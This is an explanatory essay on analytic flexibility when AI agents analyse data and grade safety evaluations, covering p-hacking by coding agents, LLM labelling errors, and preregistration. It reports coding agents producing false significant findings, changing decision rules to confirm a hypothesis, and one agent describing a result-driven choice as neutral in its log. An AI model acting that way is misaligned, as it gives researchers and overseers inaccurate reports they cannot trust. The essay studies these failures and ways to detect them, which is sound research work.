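In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI analysts study four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each analyst received a one-paragraph belief about the answer and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, then fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reported analyses. Human reviewers with PhD-level statistical training also checked a sample of 40. In 78% of these, at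 least two of three reviewers found no major error, although the reviewers often disagreed with one another.

AI analysts with opposite beliefs about immigration reported effects that differed by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.028 between human teams with opposite views. A gap of 0.008 remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. The two sides' results were almost identical in the first round, moved apart as the analysts decided what to try next, and moved further apart when they chose what to report. In one case, two analysts found nearly the same small negative effect. The one with anti-immigration beliefs treated it as evidence, while the one with pro-immigration beliefs attributed it to differences between countries and added controls.

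This kind of steering seems to be fading as models improve. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same immigration question to two coding agents (language models that write and run code), Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Telling the agents that they held an anti-immigration belief barely changed their average estimates. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) reran Miao and colleagues' experiment for *Inference After Coding Agents*. They reproduced the effect with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna.

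### Asking coding agents for a result

Coding agents sometimes refuse to search for statistically significant results. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions on data from four published studies that had found no effect. Both agents refused a plain request to produce significant results and called it misconduct. But according to Miao and colleagues, other explicit prompts can get such agents to inflate their estimates.

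Alizadeh and colleagues used a more polite request, asking the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code then concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. Yet the share of its estimates that were significantly negative, the direction the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%.

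The difference was mostly in how Claude Code got from estimates to a verdict. Under the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions cited a decision rule it had written beforehand, such as requiring at least four of six outcomes to be significantly negative. Under the confirmatory prompt, only 2 of 20 did. A reviewer who compared only the estimates would have missed Claude Code's change of verdict. Codex's verdicts hardly changed, going from 3 supportive runs to 5.

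In November 2026, Gunsilius and colleagues tested a request that many researchers would consider normal. They simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, in which the programme had no effect on anything. They asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study, and told them to explain their choice and discuss its exploratory nature. The agents reported significant effects in most datasets:

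| Agent's model | Datasets with a reported p-value of 0.05 or less |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

The trial measured nine outcomes at two times. If the 18 results were independent and an agent reported the most significant one, it would find a false effect 60% of the time. Choosing among outcomes therefore can't alone account for GPT-6-Luna's 98% rate, and the agent must also have varied other choices, such as the subgroup or covariates. GPT-6-Luna also found false effects in 97% of datasets from three real experiments in which the treatment had been shuffled or invented.

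A model's restraint can also vary by task. Using data from a famous study of minimum wages, Gunsilius and colleagues asked models for the "most statistically compelling finding". GPT-6-Luna was 1.9 times as likely to report its chosen analysis when that analysis was significant, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such preference. It declined to lead with its strongest finding, and its stated reason was that choosing the lowest of about 30 p-values would exaggerate the evidence. Yet the same model reported false effects in 74% of the simulated trials.

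### Rerunning the agent to correct its p-value

Gelman and Loken's question, what the analyst would have done with different data, has no checkable answer when the analyst is a person. An agent can be reset and run again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value in four steps:

1. Run the agent on the full data and record its chosen analysis and p-value, *u*.
2. Draw many smaller samples from the data and apply that analysis to each. Separate the samples in which its p-value is *u* or lower from the rest.
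3. Rerun the agent on samples of both kinds, with the same prompt, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again.
4. Let a₁ be the share of favourable samples in which it does, and a₀ the share of the others. The corrected p-value is

u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same. In one test, GPT-6-Luna reported that immigration reduced support for helping the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.0123. It chose the same analysis again in 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 others, so the corrected p-value is about 0.030. In its log, the agent described its comparison of outcomes as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but the reruns indicate that the results did influence its choice.

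In the simulated trials with no effect, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1%. It also made real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the corrected test. The method requires hundreds of reruns for each analysis, and in 19 of 99 datasets the agent never chose its original analysis again. It also assumes that the person doesn't change the prompt after seeing results, so it doesn't cover much of how people use coding agents.

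### LLM hacking

Choices about AI tools can also change the data before any analysis begins. When researchers use a language model to label text, their choice of model, prompt or settings can lead to wrong conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) calls this "LLM hacking", whether it is accidental or deliberate.

Baumann and colleagues took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, such as identifying a text's political ideology. They had 18 models do the tasks with different prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels. The conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Missing a real effect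 was more common than finding a false one.

The error rate reached nearly 70% when the p-value was close to 0.05. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because Baumann and colleagues count p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 as opposite conclusions. The best models in the study are also well behind today's. Better labelling reduced the risk of error, but even highly accurate models remained susceptible.

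Someone who deliberately chose among the tested models and a few paraphrased prompts could do much more damage:

| Aim | Hypotheses for which some configuration achieved it |
|---|---|
| Create a significant effect where there is none | 94.4% |
| Hide a real effect | 98.1% |
| Reverse the direction of a real effect | 68.3% |

But the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. As in Rewolinski and colleagues' constructed multiverse, a choice can matter little on average and still change a particular result. Careful prompt writing therefore gives little protection against someone who tries several prompts and reports only one.

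Human labels helped more. With 100 human labels and no LLM labels, the false positive rate fell to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and LLM labels without a correction. Corrections similar to prediction-powered inference brought false positives down to their nominal rate, but some raised the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points. A safety test that used one of those corrections would miss real harm more often.

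Researchers have similar analytic flexibility when they use language models to simulate people. *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* reran a published study with 66 defensible configurations of simulated survey respondents. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

### When AI grades the outputs and writes the code

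Safety evaluators increasingly use AI for both scoring and analysis. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used two LLM judges to score how sycophantic GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, used an LLM judge to score 8,830 responses and Claude to write the analysis scripts to the author's specification. Gringras's benchmark study also used AI for both.

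Selecting a judge and selecting an analysis can compound. If a developer can choose among three judges and an agent can choose among ten analyses of each judge's grades, there are 30 possible results, and the final report may describe only one. If the agent picks a favourable analysis without being told to, the developer may not know that the agent selected it.

An agent that searches for a significant result produces false alarms in an uplift trial, but false reassurance in a test of whether a failure rate is below 8%. The experiments with coding agents mostly concern searches for an effect, so they provide less evidence about an agent asked to hide a danger. However, Baumann and colleagues' figures suggest that hiding a real effect is at least as easy as producing a false one.

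### Cheap selection and what it requires

Bertran and colleagues worry that defensible analyses will become so abundant that anyone can find one to support a preferred conclusion. Someone could do this without giving the AI a persona. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, 10% of Claude Code's runs supported the hypothesis under a neutral prompt. At that rate, someone who ran the agent 22 times would have a 90% chance of getting at least one report that supported the hypothesis. The 22 runs would cost about $37 at the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues paid.

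Bertran and colleagues say researchers should disclose their exact prompts along with their code and data. That would expose the confirmation-seeking personas, but not the other 21 runs, and few readers would be alarmed by a request for a "compelling, defensible finding". An evaluator should therefore also disclose:

- how many runs were started, including abandoned ones, with their logs
- every model, judge and prompt tried, with its results
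- the rule for choosing which run to report, and when it was set
- the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, and when it was set

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a protocol that records what the agent tried, limits what it can change, and tests the final choice on data kept out of the search. Model evaluators can often create such held-out data by writing new prompts. However, a developer who controls the log can still omit a whole set of runs, so the record would be convincing only if an outside party hosted the agent or the held-out data.

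### Routine multiverse analyses and what they require

The ease of running analyses with AI could also make analytic flexibility much easier to see. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) describes asking Claude Code to reproduce a published study and extend it with a multiverse analysis. With little guidance, Claude Code varied the structure of the statistical model and proposed varying the Bayesian priors. A regulator could ask every developer for a multiverse analysis, where previously it might have had to accept a single analysis.

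AI analysts can also test whether a report leaves out anything important. Bertran and colleagues gave them one human team's documented method from the football study and let them fill in the missing details. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices had little effect. Widely scattered estimates would have meant that the team needed to describe its method more precisely.

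Miao and colleagues propose summarising such a collection with an m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Among the human analyses of immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if people had chosen at random from the AI-generated analyses. Selective reporting could explain the difference, but so could people using methods that the AI analysts rarely used.

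AI agents tend to repeat the same analytic choices. Alizadeh and colleagues found that two statistical models produced by Codex typically shared about 70% of their recorded choices, compared with 45% for two produced by humans. Half of Claude Code's runs used the same 13-country sample as the original immigration study, compared with a quarter of the human teams. A thousand runs of one agent may therefore cover fewer of the possible analyses than a few dozen people would.

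An unremarkable m-value also doesn't rule out selection. GPT-6-Luna's immigration result had an m-value of 0.23, even though the agent was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when it looked favourable. The m-value compares a result with other analyses of the same data, while the reruns test whether different data would have changed the choice.

When AI agents generate a multiverse of analyses, the evaluator should therefore name the models and prompts used, report how many runs the auditor removed and why, and show the full range of estimates before and after the removals. Otherwise, a developer could choose agents or an auditor that make a safety result look robust.

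## Registering the analysis before the data are collected

AI agents can run hundreds of defensible analyses of one dataset, and a reader of the final report can't tell how many the evaluator discarded. An evaluator who preregisters chooses the analysis before there are any results. Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials, and psychologists took up the practice in the 2010s. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Michelle Vaccaro argues that anyone who runs behavioural experiments on language models should preregister them too.

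### Anchoring measured in 2,430 ways

Vaccaro's demonstration concerns anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. People who are first asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 miles usually guess a greater length than people first asked about 500 miles. Researchers measure this with an anchoring index, where 0 means the anchor had no effect and 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchor did. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

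Vaccaro measured the index in language models under every combination of six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Nine, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt | Human-like persona; incentive; none |
| Distance of the anchor | High; medium; low |
| How the anchor appears | In a comparison; embedded in the text; incidentally |
| Question | Five estimation questions |
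| Outliers | Keep; drop |

This gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2, or 2,430, versions of the experiment. The index ranged from negative values, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to values above 1. Depending on which versions a researcher reported, language models could appear to anchor as people do, not at all, or in reverse.

Testing several models doesn't necessarily help. A paper could report consistent anchoring "across three models from different families" after testing nine, and there are 84 ways to pick three models from nine. If each model independently has a 40% chance of giving a human-like index, at least three of the nine will give one 77% of the time, while three models named in advance will all give one only 6.4% of the time.

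The 2,430 results don't all estimate the same quantity, though. Some models may really anchor more than others, and a distant anchor may have a different effect from a near one. Only the outlier rule is a choice about how to analyse the same responses, while the other five choices change the experiment. The demonstration is therefore a warning about general claims, such as "language models anchor like people". A claim about one product, with its own model and system prompt, leaves fewer choices open. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models anchor.

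### Low cost and many choices

Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents are unusually exposed to analytic flexibility because they are cheap to rerun and leave many choices open. Experiments on people are too expensive for researchers to try every version, and ordinary machine learning benchmarks come with fixed questions and standard metrics.

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, argued instead that preregistration works when experiments are expensive, but that its benefit is hard to see when one costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. At that rate, running all 2,430 versions one after another would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours. The 14 attempts that give a model at the safety threshold a more than 50% chance of falsely passing would cost $14 and take seven minutes. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, which is convincing when the developer wants a particular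 answer.

Low cost makes it easier for others to check a result, and some machine learning researchers think that publishing the code is enough. Vaccaro answers that published code lets others repeat the version of the analysis the researcher kept but doesn't reveal the abandoned ones. Outsiders could try other versions, but few reviewers have the time, and for many safety evaluations they also lack access to the private prompts or the unreleased model.

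### Filling in the template

Vaccaro proposes a template for registering these experiments. The right-hand column below applies it to the developer's 1,000-prompt test of whether a model's failure rate is below 8%.

| Field | What the researcher records | Entry for the 1,000-prompt test |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Primary outcome, statistical test and threshold | Report "below 8%" if at most 65 answers are failures, and otherwise "not shown to be below 8%" |
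| Model | Exact version and access date; for downloadable models, the checkpoint and any compression | Version number of the release candidate and the dates of the test |
| Settings | Temperature, random seeds, token limits, timeouts and retry limits | The product's own settings, with one answer per prompt |
| Prompts | Every word, including system messages and examples | The product's system prompt and a random sample of 1,000 harmful prompts |
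| Pilot history | Prompts and models already tried, and whether the results shaped the plan | Four grading guides tried on 50 other prompts |
| Grading | For an LLM judge, its version, its full prompt, and what happens if it refuses or judges disagree | Two people grade every answer and a third settles disagreements; a named LLM judge's grades are a secondary result |
| Refusals and broken answers | Whether to exclude them, retry, fill in a value or give them their own category | A refusal is safe; an empty answer gets one retry and then counts as a failure |
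| Exclusions | Rules for dropping responses | None |
| Robustness checks | Every variant, with a promise to report them all | Two other system prompts |
| Exploratory analyses | A label that separates them from the main test | Failure rates by language |
| Sharing | Where the outputs, data and code will go | Complete logs to the regulator |

The researcher also confirms that data collection hasn't started.

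The rule for broken answers could decide the result. Suppose the graders find 58 failures, and 12 other answers are still empty after a retry. The registered rule counts the empty answers as failures, so the total is 70 and the model doesn't pass. If the evaluator left them out, the total would be 58 of 988, and the model would pass comfortably. Both rules are defensible, but an evaluator who picks one after seeing the counts knows which one would let the model pass.

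For longer tasks, the grading field needs more detail. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe software from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing records of AI agents at work. They point out that the evaluator chooses the judge model, its instructions and the unit it labels, which might be a single action or a chain of them. Their software divides each run into phases using a fixed list of labels that the evaluator defines beforehand, and it stores the judge's settings. Fixing the list in advance prevents an evaluator from inventing a category to suit a surprising run. The labels may still be wrong, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement between judges doesn't make them correct.

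### Evidence from other sciences

The strictest form of preregistration is the registered report. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data. If it accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. Later changes must be minor and need an editor's approval. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted it.

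*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 randomly chosen psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Studies of ordinary preregistration, in which nobody has to approve the plan, show smaller differences or none. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 non-preregistered ones on similar topics from the same years. They expected fewer positive results and smaller effects in the preregistered studies, but found no significant difference in either. Vaccaro mistakenly cites this paper as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*,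 found a small difference among 2,006 sports science papers.

*Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) examines a registry for parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. The registry's administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study before accepting it, and researchers can't hide or change the plan once testing begins.

| Comparison | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, other studies |
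|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz, both kinds of preregistration | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues, both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues, ordinary preregistration | 69% | 68% |
| Bennett and colleagues, sports science | 45% | 57% |
| Wiseman and Watt, reviewed registry | 16% | 47% |

In the last row, there may be no real effects to find. If psychic abilities don't exist, sound tests at the 5% level should support about 5% of the hypotheses. The unregistered studies supported more than nine times that share, and the registered ones still supported about three times that share, perhaps because of flaws that registration doesn't fix, such as participants picking up clues through ordinary senses.

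### Why these comparisons don't prove cause

None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to preregister. Van den Akker and colleagues suggest that researchers who preregister may be more junior, more conscientious or more concerned about good practice. The preregistered studies in their sample had a median sample size of 216, compared with 116 for the others, and 55% based their sample size on a power analysis, compared with 23%. Preregistering may have led to better planning, or researchers who plan carefully may have been more likely to preregister.

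Registered reports also change which results get published. Suppose psychologists who don't use registered reports got positive results 44% of the time and never searched for significance. If all their positive results were published, but only about one in 30 of their negative ones, 96% of published results would be positive. Scheel and colleagues name two plausible causes of the lower rate of positive results in registered reports, less publication bias and less inflation of error rates, but their comparison can't separate them.

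Van den Akker and colleagues may have found no difference in the share of positive results between preregistered and other studies partly because they counted results differently in the two groups. In the preregistered studies they counted results that matched a registered hypothesis, while in the others they counted nearly every result that wasn't a check or labelled exploratory. They think that including minor results lowered the share of positive results in the studies that weren't preregistered. Most earlier studies had put that share at 79% or more.

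Wiseman and Watt's study has similar limits. Only 38 of the 53 confirmatory studies in the registry had posted results, and Watt helped found the registry. Wiseman and Watt call their findings "indicative rather than definitive". Still, the two largest gaps in the table come from the two systems where someone reviews the plan, which is some reason to prefer reviewed plans.

This evidence is also harder to apply to AI safety because all six comparisons treat fewer positive results as a sign of success. Psychologists usually want positive results, but a developer running an uplift trial may want a null one. The developer could register a small trial with an insensitive outcome measure, follow the plan exactly and report no significant uplift. To prevent this, the plan has to specify how large an uplift the trial must rule out.

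### Thresholds withdrawn before the data

A registered rule can also be badly designed. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, studies whether language models can tell a command from text that merely contains one. For example, a model should output a word when a user asks it to, but not when the same request appears in a webpage it is summarising. Reynolds froze pass marks for a planned study of this ability, then withdrew them before collecting any of the study's data.

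The study will measure how much a model's behaviour changes when the same words gain or lose the authority of a command. For each kind of test, at least three of four sets of prompts had to show an effect whose 95% interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points. At least 90% of responses in each condition also had to be correct. To allow for irrelevant changes, such as rewording, the rule subtracted the largest shift they produced from the effect.

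The first defect is that estimates that clear a threshold exaggerate the true effect on average. Suppose the true effect is 30 points, each estimate has a standard error of 10, and the 95% interval must lie above 20. An estimate then has to exceed 39.6 to pass, which happens 17% of the time. The estimates that pass average 45 points, 50% more than the true effect. If the interval only had to exclude zero, 85% of estimates would pass, and they would average 33 points.

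This exaggerates the size of the effect without making false passes more common. If the true effect were exactly 20 points, a set of prompts would still pass only 2.5% of the time. The exaggeration matters when an evaluator reports the 45 points as the strength of a safeguard. The rule would also have missed most real effects. With a true effect of 30 points and independent sets of prompts, the chance that at least three of the four would pass is less than 2%.

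One estimate in Reynolds's pilot is probably exaggerated. Three LLM judges graded the same 54 answers, first with the expected answer shown and then with it hidden. For one judge, hiding the expected answer lowered agreement with Reynolds's labels on policy compliance by 16.7 points, the largest drop of the three. Partial pooling across the judges reduced the estimated drop to 9.7 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 25.7.

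The second defect is that subtracting the largest of several noisy shifts subtracts too much. Suppose four irrelevant changes have no true effect, and the evaluator measures each with a standard error of 10 points. By chance, the largest measured shift will average about 15 points in either direction. Subtracting 15 from a true effect of 30 leaves about 15, so a model that should clear the 20-point mark appears to fall short. With 16 times as many responses, the standard error would fall to 2.5 points, and the evaluator would subtract only about 4 points too many on average.

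Reynolds now subtracts an average shift instead of the largest. That removes the bias but could hide a real problem, because one harmful rewording among four harmless ones barely changes the average. An evaluator who cares about the worst case would do better to collect enough data to measure the shift from each rewording precisely.

The 20 points and the 90% remain as planning figures for deciding how much data the study needs. The study will report one pooled effect with its uncertainty, and any decision will depend on that estimate and the stated weight given to each kind of error. This is statistically sounder than the old rule but leaves more to judgement. If a regulator used this approach, the developer would have to register those weights too. Otherwise, it could adjust them after seeing the estimate.

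Since Reynolds had no data from the planned study, the change couldn't have favoured a result. Both defects follow from the form of the rule, so anyone could have found them by simulating it before registration.

### A privacy audit that never ran its main analysis

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) changed their analysis much more in *Exploratory As-Analyzed No-Detection of Culturally-Marked Predicate-Triggered PII Amplification*. They studied a system that looks up documents and uses a language model to answer questions about them. They tested whether it leaks more personal information, such as phone numbers, when a question includes a cultural stereotype about the person. They used names from four cultures, with 100 comparisons for each.

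Their plan was to ask the system to summarise a document, filter its answer with the safety model Llama Guard 3, and count the leaks that remained. Instead, they asked for the information directly, replaced the filter with a simpler one that matches character patterns, and counted leaks before filtering. Each replacement changed the estimand, and the new analysis measured what the model produces before anything blocks it rather than what reaches a user.

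They had a good reason for changing the request. Asking for a summary led to leaks 96–100% of the time before filtering, so stereotypes had almost no room to raise the rate. That doesn't explain why they left out the registered filter, which might have lowered it. They say only that they didn't run Llama Guard 3 and that deployed systems use pattern matching.

Li and colleagues found a significant difference in one of their four main comparisons, in the opposite direction to their hypothesis. For Latin American names, the model leaked information 70% of the time when questions contained a stereotype and 80% of the time when they were neutral (p = 0.006). They found two reasons to distrust this result. First, in 17 of 20 answers about names, the model had repeated the name in the question. Leaving names out of the analysis raised the p-value to 0.039, above their corrected threshold of 0.0125.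 Second, the neutral questions had used only three phrases, and a rerun with seven others lowered their leak rate to 70%, which removed the difference.

Li and colleagues state that the paper has "no confirmatory endpoint" and label every test exploratory or a sensitivity analysis. They list eight deviations and report that they detected no effect, which they distinguish from evidence that there is none. With 80 to 100 comparisons per culture, they could reliably detect only differences of about 11 to 13 points or more.

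These labels are accurate, and the plan made them possible. Without it, a reader could not know that the paper had set out to measure something else. But the plan was in the team's own project files, and the team had postponed publishing it because the paper was under anonymous review. Readers therefore have to trust the team's account of what it said. The result also gives no information about leaks that get past Llama Guard 3, so a developer who cited it as evidence that a filtered product is safe would be misusing it.

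### Vague plans, hidden pilots and new models

Many registered plans do little to constrain researchers. Bennett and colleagues found 134 preregistered sports science papers that stated a hypothesis, of which 93 had registered either a different hypothesis or none. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two had followed their plans completely, and nine disclosed none of their deviations.

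Review can make plans more specific. In the parapsychology registry, nearly every submission needed revision before the administrators would accept it. AI evaluators can also register the analysis as code, which leaves much less open to interpretation than a written description does. Reynolds first ran the planned analysis on invented data. The program produces no result if runs are missing or the prompts differ from the registered ones.

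A developer could also run the evaluation privately, keep what works and then register it. Vaccaro relies on the pilot history to discourage this, and accepts that dishonest researchers can lie. The damage depends on whether the registered test uses new data. Suppose a model is exactly at the 8% threshold and a developer secretly tries ten sets of 1,000 prompts. The model then has a 40% chance of passing at least once. If the developer registers a set that the model passed and the model gives the same answers again, it is certain to pass the official test. If a regulator draws new prompts after registration, the model's chance of passing is 5%, whatever the developer did beforehand.

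Running an honest pilot narrows the claim that a test can support, but it doesn't invalidate the test. If a developer tries ten system prompts and registers the safest, a test on new prompts gives a valid failure rate for that system prompt, but not for a product that uses a different one.

New models arrive quickly, and Pilditch and colleagues note that evaluators have less and less time to examine each one. To save time, an evaluator can register one plan for a family of evaluations and add only the version for each model. Providers may change a model without changing its name, so Vaccaro recommends recording the access date and keeping complete logs.

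A plan can also include rules for responding to surprising results. Vaccaro gives the example of adding more context if accuracy in a pilot is below 20% and switching to harder questions if it is above 90%. Li and colleagues could have registered their change of request in the same way, perhaps with a rule to switch to direct requests if summaries leaked information more than 95% of the time.

Another objection is that any single registered version is arbitrary when thousands are possible. Vaccaro replies that researchers can register a multiverse and a rule for combining its results. In the 1,000-prompt test, the developer could register three system prompts and claim a rate below 8% for all of them only if the model passes the test with each one. Like requiring a minimum score on each benchmark, this rule needs no correction for multiple tests.

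Sometimes researchers find a flaw in the registered analysis only after seeing the results. In one of Reynolds's pilot questions, a model was told to follow "the previous instruction" when there were two candidates, and the expected behaviour was to ask which one. All three models picked one instead, but they didn't all pick the same one. Reynolds now doubts that asking was the only acceptable response, but has left the scoring unchanged and will ask people who haven't seen the models' answers to reassess the question.

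When researchers depart from a plan, they can report both the registered and the revised analysis. Van den Akker and colleagues realised late that hypotheses predicting no effect made their comparison unfair, so they removed those hypotheses. They also reported the registered analysis. The two p-values were 0.96 and 0.98, so the change did not affect their conclusion. Nobody can make this comparison for the privacy audit until someone runs its registered analysis.
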